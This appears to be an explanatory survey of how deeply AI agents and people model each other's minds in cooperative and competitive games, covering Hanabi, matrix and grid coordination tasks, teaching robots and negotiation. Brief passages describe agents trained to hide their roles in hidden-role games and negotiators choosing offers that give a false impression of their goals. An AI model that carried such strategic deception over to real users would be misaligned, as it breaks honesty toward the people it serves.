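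A toy game shows why the expectation about the future matters. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or quit for 1 point. Strangers have no agreed meaning for the light, so Alice's best choice is to remove the barrier, which leaves the pair with 5 points. Off-belief agents learn this at level 1. A level-1 agent in a cognitive hierarchy quits because it expects Bob to act randomly even after he sees the pet. At higher levels, agents in the hierarchy do use the light, but separate training runs give it opposite meanings, so pairs of agents from different runs either win 10 points or lose 10.

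The next table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The K-level results come from the version that trained all levels together. The human-like partner is a program trained to imitate people's moves on a games website.

| Level | K-level: with itself | K-level: separately trained partner | K-level: human-like partner | Off-belief: with itself | Off-belief: separately trained partner | Off-belief: human-like partner |
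|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.95 | 4.55 | 3.70 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| 2 | 14.97 | 15.67 | 9.95 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| 3 | 20.00 | 20.67 | 13.38 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| 4 | 21.28 | 21.05 | 14.09 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| 5 | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 | – | – | – |

The steep rise in K-level scores overstates the value of depth. At level 1, K-level agents are trained as if their partner will keep moving at random, which makes hints almost pointless. Level-1 off-belief agents infer just as little from their partner's past moves, but they don't assume that future moves will be random, and they score nearly 21. Much of the K-level rise therefore comes from correcting that assumption.

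The off-belief scores better measure the value of reading intentions into hints. Level 1 resembles the lowest levels of the word game, where the listener takes hints literally and the speaker chooses hints for that listener. A level-2 agent interprets hints as coming from such a speaker, the step that raised 0.5 to 0.6 in the word game. In Hanabi, this step adds about 2.4 points with a separately trained partner and 2.5 with a human-like one. Levels 3 and 4 together add only another 0.5 points with the separately trained partner and 0.7 with the human-like one.

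The later levels don't help with every partner, either. Off-belief scores rose at each level, from 13.21 to 21.78, with a program that mostly hints colours. With one that mostly hints numbers, they peaked at 15.99 at level 2 and fell to 14.46 at level 4. Level 2 was also best in three-player games with human-like partners.

Training an agent for a range of partners can help as much as adding another level. Cui and colleagues trained an extra agent to play well with all the K-level agents, giving most of the weight to the top two. It scored 23.29 with separately trained partners and 16.59 with the human-like partner, beating the level 5 agent in both cases. They describe 16.59 as the best score so far with the human-like partner. They measured 16.00 for off-belief learning at level 4, but Hu and colleagues had reported 16.76 for it, so the two methods are too close to rank on this evidence.

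### What people read into hints

Researchers can measure directly whether players use more than the literal content of hints. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated the chance that each played card would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards, and subtracted the actual failure rate. Across five levels of off-belief agents, the difference grew from 1.6 to 21.7 percentage points. On a literal reading, the cards played by the highest-level agents looked three times as risky as those played by the lowest-level agents, yet they failed less often. For pairs of people, the difference was 26.2 points.

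Their analysis of games between people and programs comes close to a direct test of the condition. Participants played with one of three programs. Two choose hints by reasoning about what the person will do with them, while the third gives informative hints and ignores intent. People took about the same risks with all three, playing cards with a literal failure chance of 38% to 41%. But 34.4% of the cards they played with the third program failed, compared with 14.4% with the better of the other two. The contrast held when the same person played with different programs. So reading intentions into hints helped mainly when the partner had chosen the hints with intent.

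However, the gap does not measure how many levels of theory of mind the players use. A partner that follows a fixed rule of hinting playable cards also produces a gap, and a player could learn to exploit that rule from experience without modeling the partner's beliefs.

### Where Hanabi stands now

Hanabi is nearly solved for agents with a familiar partner. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) cite an average of 24.61 out of 25 for a program playing with itself. To test play with unfamiliar partners, they used more than 100,000 two-player human games to build stand-ins for people. Off-belief level 4, which uses no human data, leads their original two-player ranking with 21.04. The stand-ins score 22.76 with one another, and an agent trained on the full set of human games scores 22.59 with them. Knowing the partner's actual conventions therefore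 adds about 1.5 points over four levels of reasoning from scratch.

Language models scored much lower in the same test. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, averaged 5.43 with the two-player stand-ins, and 9.91 when its instructions described the human conventions. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, while experienced people averaged 18 to 23. These models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the scoring was more lenient because teams kept their points after losing all their lives.

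Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Hanabi*, scored the two orders separately by asking 14 models to explain themselves during five-player games. The first-order score measured how well the player who received a hint understood the reason for it, and the second-order score measured how well the player who gave the hint predicted that interpretation. Across models, game results correlated more strongly with the first-order score (0.76) than with the second-order one (0.58). The researchers conclude that developers should prioritize first-order theory of mind. That goes further than the evidence, because a generally stronger model is likely to do better in the game and on both scores, and they did not vary one order while holding the other fixed.

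Newer models still have trouble with unfamiliar partners. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the cat-and-dog game. In one game, Gemini turned the light on to mean "cat", but GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog" and called this the natural convention. Most failures in a reduced version of Hanabi also happened because one player relied on a convention that the other did not follow. More reasoning did not reliably help. Greater reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the barrier, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

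Extra levels cannot solve this problem because the light, unlike "blue" in the word game, has no literal meaning for them to build on. A literal listener gives cat and dog a probability of 1/2 each. A speaker who models that listener has no reason to prefer on or off, so the next listener also ends up at 1/2, and so does every listener above. The players need to notice that they share no convention. When Hayler and colleagues gave both models a short instruction to avoid signals that could just as well mean the opposite, the models consistently removed the barrier. The same instruction made them too cautious in games where they had time to build a convention as they played.

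## Partners who reason to different depths

Pitliya and colleagues' first-order agent avoided a collision because its zero-order partner headed straight for the centre. If both agents had been first-order, each would have expected the other to go ahead, and both might have given way. An agent's success can therefore depend less on its own order than on how well that order fits its partner's.

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this by pairing language-model agents of orders 0, 1 and 2 in every combination. All ran on Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B. The zero-order agent chose its action from a description of the situation. The others first predicted their partner's move by simulating a partner one order below themselves, then chose the action that fitted the prediction. Partners could not communicate, and each pairing played every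 task 30 times.

In the simplest task, a matrix game, each agent chooses A or B. Both score 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match, so an agent can score at most 75 over 15 rounds. In one version the agents see only their partner's last move, and in the other they see how often their partner has chosen each option. Both agents start every game with the same choice, because a pair that started with different choices could keep repeating them.

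In the two grid tasks, each agent has to reach its own goal without colliding or swapping places with the other. The second grid is so narrow that one agent must step away from its goal to let the other pass. The last task is a version of Overcooked. The table averages the results across both player orders and counts a failed run as having taken the maximum number of steps.

| Orders paired | Matrix game, last move (points) | Matrix game, counts (points) | First grid (steps, limit 30) | Second grid (steps, limit 30) | Overcooked (steps, limit 100) |
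|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 97.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 44.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 |

How well a pair does depends on both agents' orders. A first-order agent does very well with a zero-order or second-order partner and badly with another first-order agent. Lim and colleagues' first-order agents did work well together in Overcooked, but one cook was usually closer to the task and both could see which. Mu and colleagues made their kitchen symmetrical, so the agents couldn't use distance to settle who goes first.

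### Why the scores are 75 or 0

The scores in the last-move game follow from the definitions. Suppose both agents have just chosen A. A zero-order agent expects its partner to repeat A, so it switches to B. A first-order agent expects a zero-order partner to switch to B, so it stays with A. A second-order agent expects a first-order partner to stay with A, so it switches to B.

If one agent switches and the other stays, their choices differ in the first round. All three kinds of agent then keep their choices, so the pair scores in all 15 rounds. Two agents that both switch move together from A to B and back, and two that both stay keep choosing A, so neither pair ever scores.

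The pattern continues at higher orders. With two options, the best response is always the opposite of the partner's predicted choice, so two extra levels of reasoning cancel out. After a clash, agents of even order switch and agents of odd order stay. A pair coordinates when one agent's order is even and the other's is odd. In this game, the second-order agent follows the same rule as the zero-order agent and gains nothing from its extra reasoning.

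Parity also explains why two first-order agents score 0 in the version with counts, where the other poorly matched pairs sometimes succeed. Agents of even order choose whichever option their partner has used less. Two of them keep returning the counts to a tie, where each chooses at random, so they occasionally pick different options and stay coordinated afterwards. A first-order agent sticks with the option it has used more, so two that both start with A never reach a tie.

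The grids and the kitchen have a similar structure whenever both agents want the same tile. The zero-order agent goes ahead, the first-order agent gives way, and the second-order agent goes ahead because it expects its partner to give way. These tasks are better evidence than the last-move game. The 30 runs of each pairing in that game gave identical scores, and they mainly confirm that the model followed its instructions.

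Mu and colleagues explain their results differently. They argue that because an agent of order *k* assumes its partner is of order *k* − 1, it works best with partners exactly one order above or below. A study of a cooperative card game in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) similarly recommends that one partner play exactly one level above the other, because an agent that allows too much for its partner leaves its own cards unplayable. But among orders 0, 1 and 2, the pairs one order apart are also the only pairs that combine an odd and an even order, so Mu and colleagues' results can't show which explanation is right.

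Pairing order 0 with order 3 would test whether the partners' orders have to be adjacent. A third-order agent expects a second-order partner to switch after a clash, so it stays. The zero-order agent switches, so the pair should score 75, even though the third-order agent is wrong about how its partner thinks. If the orders do have to be adjacent, the pair should fail. A low score could also mean that the language model failed to track three nested predictions, so the experimenters would need to check that the third-order agent did stay after a clash.

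Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, found the same cancellation in a bargaining game. Two players each claim items from a pool *q* and get nothing if their claims add up to more than *q*. The best response to a claim of *s* is to claim the rest, *q* − *s*, and the best response to that is *s* again, so level 2 makes the same claim as level 0. Choices also repeat in rock-paper-scissors. To delay the repetition, Zhang and Sarkar built a five-player game in which the choices for successive levels, starting at level 0, are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. The sequence then returns to 20, so the game can distinguish levels 0 to 9.

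Another option is to ask players what they expect. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) uses recorded beliefs to distinguish types of player who make identical choices. In the A-or-B game, though, the question would have to be what players think their partner expects of them. After a clash, zero-order and second-order agents both expect their partner to repeat its move, but only the second-order agent has a view about what its partner expects it to do.

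### Choosing a depth to fit the partner

Mu and colleagues also built an adaptive agent that estimates its partner's order during play. It runs three simulated partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and each predicts the real partner's next move. The agent picks one prediction and chooses the action that fits it. After the real partner moves, every simulated partner that predicted wrongly takes a loss of 1, even if the agent did not use its prediction. The extra simulations require more calls to the language model on each move.

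The researchers compared two ways of picking a prediction. Follow-the-Leader uses the prediction of the simulated partner with the smallest total loss. Hedge gives each simulated partner a weight, multiplies that weight by about 0.37 after a wrong prediction, and picks a partner at random with probability proportional to its weight.

In the last-move game, Follow-the-Leader scored 75 with zero-order and second-order partners and 70 with first-order partners. The 5-point difference comes from one wrong guess. The losses for all orders start at zero, and the scores fit an agent that breaks this tie in favour of order 0. It expects its partner to switch, so it stays and clashes with a first-order partner, which also stays. Order 1 then has the smallest loss, so the agent switches in the next round and scores in the remaining 14. It doesn't need to distinguish order 0 from order 2 because both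 call for the same response.

When two Follow-the-Leader agents play each other, they score 0. Each begins by expecting the other to switch, so both stay. Each then expects the other to stay, so both switch. All three losses are equal again, and the cycle restarts. Each agent learns correctly from what it sees, but its partner is learning the same thing at the same time.

Two Hedge agents average 68.17 points, because choosing at random lets one switch while the other stays. At the start, two of the three simulated partners predict a switch, so each agent stays with probability 2/3 and switches with probability 1/3. The chance that exactly one of them switches is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 44%. When the changing weights in later rounds are included, the pair should lose about 1.3 rounds before it coordinates, for an average of 68.6 points, close to the measured score. On the two grids, pairs of Hedge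 agents took 7.6 and 8.6 steps, compared with 20.9 and 27.2 for pairs of Follow-the-Leader agents. In Overcooked the two methods took almost the same number of steps, 50.5 and 51.2.

Deeper reasoning alone would not have solved the Follow-the-Leader pair's problem. If two identical agents are in identical situations and neither acts at random, they will make the same choice however deeply they reason. To choose differently, they need something that distinguishes them, such as a coin toss or an agreed rule about who gives way.

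Knowing that the partner is a copy doesn't supply that difference, and it can encourage false confidence. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that it was playing the cat-and-dog game with an identical instance of itself, it removed the barrier in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. It turned the light on whether it saw the cat or the dog, so the light gave its partner no information.

### What the weights measure

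The adaptive agent also played Overcooked with two partners that do not use language models. One, Greedy, is a planning program. The other, PBT, learned the game by training in a population of agents. The table gives the average weight that the adaptive agent placed on each order of theory of mind.

| Partner | Method | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Follow-the-Leader | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
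| Greedy | Hedge | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| PBT | Follow-the-Leader | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| PBT | Hedge | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Mu and colleagues conclude that neither partner shows genuine theory of mind from the adaptive agent's point of view. The low weights on order 1 support a narrower conclusion, that these partners seldom acted like an agent that gives way. As the researchers note, orders 0 and 2 often choose the same action, so a weight of 0.36 on order 2 and a weight of 0.55 on order 0 are weak evidence for and against second-order reasoning, respectively.

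The adaptive agents coordinated well even though the weights are ambiguous. Across a mixture of partners, they finished in 48.1 steps with Follow-the-Leader and 49.2 with Hedge, while the fixed-order agents took between 56.0 and 64.6. PBT, which trains specifically for the game, took 49.1 steps, so adapting the order worked about as well.

### When the fit matters less

Mu and colleagues tested the limits of their result by adding a third option to the matrix game and making the language model's choices more random. Partners still scored whenever their choices differed. In the last-move version, pairs of orders 0 and 1 kept most of their advantage, scoring 73.5 or 74.0 points depending on which agent was player 1. Pairs of orders 1 and 2 scored only 46.5 or 61.0. Pairs of orders 0 and 2, which had always failed with two options, scored 64.2 or 66.0, and pairs of first-order agents scored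 54.3.

With three options, two agents choosing at random would choose differently two-thirds of the time and score 50 points. This pairing's score of 46.5 is therefore slightly worse than having no model of the partner, although its scores varied widely from run to run.

This is probably because there is no longer a single best response. After a clash on A, a zero-order agent can move to B or C. A first-order agent can safely stay with A in either case, but if it expects its partner to choose B, then C is just as good. A second-order agent therefore has to guess which of the two its partner will pick, and each extra level adds another such guess. Because the researchers changed the number of options and the randomness together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

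### Is the person teaching?

A robot that learns from a person may also reason to a different depth than that person does. Someone demonstrating a task may simply be doing it, or may be choosing actions that will teach the robot something. Milli and Dragan (2019) call the first kind of person literal and the second pedagogic. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, they asked which kind a robot should assume when it doesn't know. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic.

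In their example, the robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to learn whether walking on the grass is too. If the grass is allowed, a literal person takes either route equally often, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that the grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A pedagogic robot lowers it to 0, reasoning that a teacher would have used the grass. If the person was just walking to the other side, the grass may well be allowed, but the pedagogic robot has ruled that out.

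Milli and Dragan prove that one kind of mismatched pair never does better than the other. Let *U*(*H*, *R*) be the payoff that the person and the robot share, with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic:

*U*(*H*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub>) ≥ *U*(*H*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>0</sub>) ≥ *U*(*H*<sub>0</sub>, *R*<sub>0</sub>) ≥ *U*(*H*<sub>0</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub>)

The first step holds because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because someone who teaches a literal robot does at least as well with it as someone who doesn't. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. A pedagogic robot with a literal person therefore does no better than any other pair.

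This is relevant to the untested pairing of orders 0 and 3. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) numbers a similar set of players from 0 to 3: a person who ignores the robot, a robot that learns from that person, a person who teaches that robot, and a robot that expects to be taught. On this numbering, the worst pair in Milli and Dragan's ranking is 0 with 3, while the three better pairs are each one level apart. All four pairs combine an even number with an odd one, so parity cannot explain the ranking. In the A-or-B game, a mistake about the partner's depth can cancel out because only the final choice matters, but it doesn't when an agent has to work out what its partner's actions mean.

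The proof compares the payoffs of robot-person pairs, not how much a robot loses by assuming the wrong kind of person. For example, a robot that wrongly assumed a literal person might get 60 instead of 100, while one that wrongly assumed a teacher might get 50 instead of 55. Choosing the better assumption requires data on the size of these losses and on how many people teach.

Milli and Dragan used routes that 60 people had taken through a grid in an earlier experiment. Each of three tile colours could be safe or deduct 2 points, so the robot had eight possible sets of rules to choose from. Some participants earned points only for their own route, while the others also earned the points of a learner who would see it. The pedagogic robot, which assumed that participants were teaching, identified the rules less accurately than the literal robot with both groups, though the difference was not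 significant for the people who were trying to teach.

Part of the explanation is that some people told to teach did not teach as the pedagogic model predicted. The literal model described 30% of them better. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's routes better did not help, because a model can predict routes better overall and still be worse at distinguishing the goals behind ambiguous actions.

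Later work is more encouraging about modelling people. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred goal, but in its experiments more accurate models consistently led to more accurate inferences.

Language models tend towards the error that Milli and Dragan warn about. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), Claude, GPT and Gemini followed incomplete instructions from a speaker who relied on context and from one who spoke literally. With the first speaker, Claude chose the contextual reading in 92.4% of cases, GPT in 98% and Gemini in 88.8%. With the literal speaker, the figures were still 92.4%, 79% and 70%, even when feedback suggested that the contextual reading was probably wrong. Claude therefore did not adjust at all, and the other two adjusted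 only partly.

### Changing the partner instead of the depth

A designer can give an agent partners that it predicts well instead of adjusting its order of theory of mind. In *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried this with a language-model project manager and four engineers who wrote programs together over five rounds. The manager used first-order or second-order theory of mind. The researchers measured cooperation by the share of engineers whose actions the manager predicted correctly.

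With a fixed team, the first-order manager scored higher than the second-order manager in the last round on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, for all five language models. Shao and colleagues suggest that the second-order manager was overthinking. On a second set, MBPP, the first-order manager scored higher with one model, the same with two and lower with two, so the evidence for overthinking is weak.

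They then let each agent rank possible partners by how closely their actions matched its predictions. An algorithm formed teams in which no two agents would both prefer each other to their current partners, and an agent could request a new match when its predictions failed. On HumanEval, the second-order manager now scored higher with four models and tied with the fifth. Its teams passed 90.0% of the tests at the first attempt, compared with 87.2% for the first-order manager's teams and 85.4% for a standard system without theory of mind.

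The algorithm selects predictable partners, and the cooperation score measures how predictable they are, so much of the rise in the score follows from the selection itself. The test results are more informative, but Shao and colleagues don't report any for a manager with a fixed team, so they can't separate the effect of matching from the effect of theory of mind.

They also formed debating teams from agents of orders 0, 1 and 2. Matching raised the win rate from 64.4% to 68.9%, compared with 62.2% for teams without theory of mind. The first-order and second-order debaters, an adjacent pair, had a cooperation rate of only 9.1% in the first round and 18.2% in the last. With 11 debates in total, those rates would correspond to one debate and two debates.

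### Adapting during play

Estimating a partner's depth from its moves is hard even for recent language models. Zhang and Sarkar gave four of them either a description of an opponent's level or 30 of its past moves. With the description, three of the models chose the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. When they were given past moves with the least noise, the four models' accuracy was 80% to 91% in one game, 55% to 66% in a five-player game, 10% to 18% in an auction and under 3% in a bargaining game.

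The remaining model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was within one level of the right answer in at least 91% of trials when it had the description, but exactly right in only 41% to 54%. In many games an error of one level does little harm. In the A-or-B game it is the worst possible error because it reverses the choice, whereas an error of two levels leaves the choice unchanged.

An agent also has to act on a correct estimate of its partner. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, found that agents in Overcooked often recognise that a partner has changed jobs but carry on with a plan made for the old one. Their agent estimates the partner's current job from its movements and replans only when the movements contradict that estimate. This narrowed the gap between what the agent knew and what it did. Simpler replanning rules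 achieved similar scores but replanned more than 100 times per game, roughly a hundred times as often. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that infers its partner's intentions and then chooses among several trained strategies, which worked better in Overcooked than using a single strategy. Neither method needs to assign the partner an order of theory of mind.

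People seem to adapt to unfamiliar partners more consistently. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) studied The Mind, a card game in which two players must put down numbered cards in ascending order without communicating. The only clue to a partner's cards is how long the partner waits. One type of programmed partner waited in proportion to the gap between its next card and the last one played. Another treated the other player's waiting as evidence about that player's cards.

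Between the first and last thirds of the game, people's error rate fell from 18.8% to 12.6% with the first type of partner and from 14.6% to 10.7% with the second. GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors from the start, but its rate barely changed with the first type, from 9.5% to 9.4%. With the second, it fell from 10.0% to 7.2%, about the same proportion as for people. The evidence that the model adapts less than people therefore comes mainly from the first type of partner, which ignored what it could infer from silence.

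## What each further level gains in competition and negotiation

When two agents share a goal, both lose if one misjudges how deeply the other reasons, but in competition the other agent can exploit the mistake. Simulations suggest that reasoning one level deeper than the opponent mostly stops helping after the second order, although in theory it should help at any depth. Designers already rely on this result. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022), for example, describes agents that try to hide their roles from other players. Each agent needs second-order theory of mind to consider how a move will look to someone who may or may not know what the agent has seen. The researchers went no deeper because earlier work had found limited benefit in doing so.

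### Four games of pure competition

The result comes from simulations by de Weerd and colleagues. Each simulated player predicts its opponent's move by considering what it would do in the opponent's place, and gives more weight to the orders of theory of mind that have predicted better so far. The players competed at four games. Each action is beaten by exactly one other in rock-paper-scissors and its five-action version, and by two others in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, which also has five actions.

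The fourth game, Limited Bidding, requires planning. Each player has five tokens, numbered 1 to 5. In each of five rounds, both players choose a token at the same time, and the higher one wins. Each token can be used only once, so a player who opens with the 5 cannot lose that round but has weaker tokens for the rest. The score is the number of rounds won minus the number lost. A player gets the best possible score, 3, by playing the 1 against the opponent's 5 and winning every other round with a token one higher than the opponent's.

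A version with three tokens shows why it helps to predict the opponent's move. If a player opens with the 1 and the opponent opens with the 3, the player loses the round but then has 2 and 3 against 1 and 2. The player will win at least one of the remaining rounds and lose neither, so it finishes 0.5 ahead on average if both choose at random from then on. By the same arithmetic, opening with the 2 against the 1, or with the 3 against the 2, also gives an average lead of 0.5. The opening therefore has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors.

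In Limited Bidding, de Weerd and colleagues varied each player's learning speed from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02, which gives 2,601 combinations. They ran 50 trials of 50 games for each combination, a total of 6.5 million games for each pair of orders. For the other games, they ran 500 shorter trials per combination, or 26 million games per pair. They plotted the scores for every combination instead of averaging them for each pair. The table shows the main patterns, on a scale from −1 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best).

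| Orders | Rock-paper-scissors | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | Order 1 leads if its learning speed is above 0.1 | Order 1 leads if its learning speed is above 0.08 |
| 2 against 1 | Order 2 leads by slightly less | Order 2 scores 0.13 less on average than order 1 did against order 0, and leads if its learning speed is above 0.12 |
| 3 against 2 | Order 3 has a small lead, above 0.5 only if the opponent never learns | Order 3 has a very small lead, above 0.1 only if the opponent never learns |
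| 4 against 3 | The faster learner wins | A tie on average, unless one player learns slowly |

In Limited Bidding, a score of 0.1 is worth 0.3 of a round per game, so a third-order player gains less than a third of a round per game against any second-order opponent that learns. Results were similar when the players differed by more than one order.

Players that reason at deeper levels do best against fast learners. A zero-order player with a learning speed of 1 expects the opponent to repeat its last move, so its choices change constantly, but a first-order player can predict them. A slow learner facing an unpredictable opponent comes to see all moves as about equally likely, so its choices depend on tiny differences in belief that the opponent can't reproduce. A player that never learns does worst, because it repeats the same move and loses nearly every round of rock-paper-scissors.

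### Why the third order gains so little

De Weerd and colleagues trace the small gain to how the second-order opponent responds when its predictions fail. Suppose a third-order player meets a second-order one. Both start with no confidence in theory of mind, so they play like zero-order players. This makes each player's first-order predictions correct, so both start to play like first-order players. Second-order predictions then become correct, and both move up to second-order play.

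The third-order player now behaves like a second-order player, which only a third-order player can predict. The second-order player's predictions all fail, so it loses confidence in them and gradually returns to zero-order play. The third-order player can exploit this by playing like a first-order player, but its opponent can predict first-order play. The opponent's confidence then recovers, and it changes strategy again. The third-order player can represent each of these strategies, but its opponent keeps abandoning them.

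This process does not depend on how many actions the game has. A game with three actions allows only three predictions, so de Weerd and colleagues considered whether the small number of actions was hiding the value of deeper reasoning. With five actions, the third-order player did better against opponents that never learn, but its lead over second-order players that do learn stayed small. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2012) had reported the same pattern in *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors*.

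Whether each action has a single best reply matters more. In the lizard-Spock version, both scissors and lizard beat paper. A zero-order player with a learning speed of 1 that has just seen paper picks one of the two at random, so a first-order opponent predicts wrongly half the time. Theory of mind generally helped less in this game than in the other two versions, and a slow-learning second-order player even lost to first-order opponents. But the third-order player did better than in the other versions when its second-order opponent learned slowly, and the fourth-order player had a very small advantage over third-order opponents.

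Theory of mind, at any level, is sometimes not the best use of an agent's resources. In additional experiments with rock-paper-scissors, players seemed to benefit more from remembering the opponent's past behaviour than from modelling its mind. In Limited Bidding, theory of mind had benefits that memory did not.

### One offer each

Researchers use the board game Colored Trails to study negotiation. Each player has a set of coloured chips and tries to reach a goal tile, handing in a chip of the matching colour for each tile they enter. Players can trade chips, and a trade can help both because each may have spare chips that the other needs.

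In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated a version in which two rival proposers each make one offer to the same responder. The responder accepts the offer that brings her closest to her goal, or neither if both would leave her worse off. Players get 50 points for reaching their goal and otherwise lose 10 points for each tile they fall short.

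A zero-order proposer asks for the chips it needs and leaves the rest. A first-order proposer also considers whether the responder would accept, but assumes that its rival does not. A second-order proposer expects its rival to consider the responder too. In one example, it predicts that the rival's offer will move the responder five tiles. It could match this offer and gain 40 points, but the responder would then choose between the two at random, so the expected gain is 20. A more generous offer lets the responder reach her goal and gains the proposer 30, so the second-order proposer makes that offer. A first-order proposer would see no need to be generous because it would expect its rival to ask for too much.

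The researchers tested every pairing of orders 0 to 4 in 10,000 random set-ups. First-order proposers scored much higher than zero-order ones, whatever the rival's order. When the rival had theory of mind, second-order proposers scored slightly higher still, a statistically significant difference, but third-order reasoning brought no consistent further gain. Against a zero-order rival, first-order proposers did best because higher-order ones overestimated the competition. Higher-order proposers also tended to give the responder more and keep less for themselves, so the responder received part of the benefit of their reasoning.

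### Taking turns to make offers

In a longer version of the game, two players take turns making offers, and neither knows the other's goal, so each offer gives information about the goal of the player making it. De Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge (2015), in *Savvy software agents can encourage the use of second-order theory of mind*, give the example of a player who offers its only dotted chip for a striped one. A first-order partner infers that the player can use the striped chip and doesn't need the dotted one, which rules out several possible goals. A second-order player anticipates this inference, so it can choose an offer that makes its goal clear or one that gives a false impression.

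In simulations of this version, two zero-order agents could negotiate well. At best, they gained over 400 points between them after about four offers, with a 500-point bonus for reaching the goal. However, each agent does better individually if it adapts more slowly to its partner. If neither adapts at all, both repeat their own offers and never reach a deal.

A first-order agent prevents this breakdown by making concessions, but a zero-order partner then takes the larger share. Second-order theory of mind makes no difference against a zero-order partner, but a second-order agent usually gets the larger share against a first-order partner. Two second-order agents divide the gains almost equally, and the learning speed that is best for each of them is also best for the pair. Their joint gain is still smaller than the most that two zero-order agents can achieve, partly because second-order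 agents open with offers they expect the other to reject.

A further level of theory of mind can be worth more to an agent than the one before it, depending on the negotiation. When each side made one offer, the first level produced most of the individual gain and the second added a little. When the sides alternated offers, the first level mainly benefited the partner, while the second benefited the agent itself if the partner also had theory of mind.

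### When experience is a poor guide

The value of theory of mind also depends on what an agent can learn without it. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) again used the game with two proposers and one responder, but varied how much changed between rounds. The board, chips and goals stayed the same in the most predictable environment, only the goals changed in the second, and all three changed in the third.

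In the simulations, theory of mind, including higher orders, was more useful in less predictable environments. A zero-order proposer can learn by trial and error which offers the responder accepts, so theory of mind adds little when nothing changes. But when goals change, an offer that worked in the last round may be useless in the next, and a proposer with theory of mind can still work out what the responder would want.

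This qualifies the rule about the second order, since the gain from a level in one environment may not carry over to another. It also suggests that designers could check how well a simple learner does before adding a model of other minds.

### People against simulated opponents

People usually reason at low orders in strategic games, but the opponent can change this. In *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents*, Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge had 16 students play the Mod game. Two players each choose a number from 1 to 24, and a player scores a point by choosing the number exactly one above the other's, with 1 counting as one above 24. Each student played 40 rounds, in two blocks of 20, against each of four opponents. Three opponents each used a fixed order of theory of mind, and the students were told which order. The fourth switched at random among those orders in every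 round.

| Opponent | Student's median wins out of 20 | Opponent's median wins out of 20 | Student's average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 16 | 0 | 3.7 seconds |
| Second-order | 5 | 3 | 5.7 seconds |
| Third-order | 3 | 2 | 6.7 seconds |
| Random order | 1 | 1 | 4.8 seconds |

A player choosing at random would win just under one round in 20. Veltman and colleagues compared the students' choices with eight possible strategies and estimated how common each was. Against the first-order opponent, the best estimates were 26% for second-order and 22% for first-order theory of mind. Against the third-order opponent, they were 23% for third-order and 21% for fourth-order. Students whose choices fitted higher orders tended to score more.

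The fourth-order result is weaker than it sounds, because 21% of 16 students is three or four people. The circle also makes it natural to track how far the opponent moves each time instead of which number it picks. The researchers point out that a zero-order player who tracks these steps behaves much like a first-order player who tracks numbers, so the estimates could be too high.

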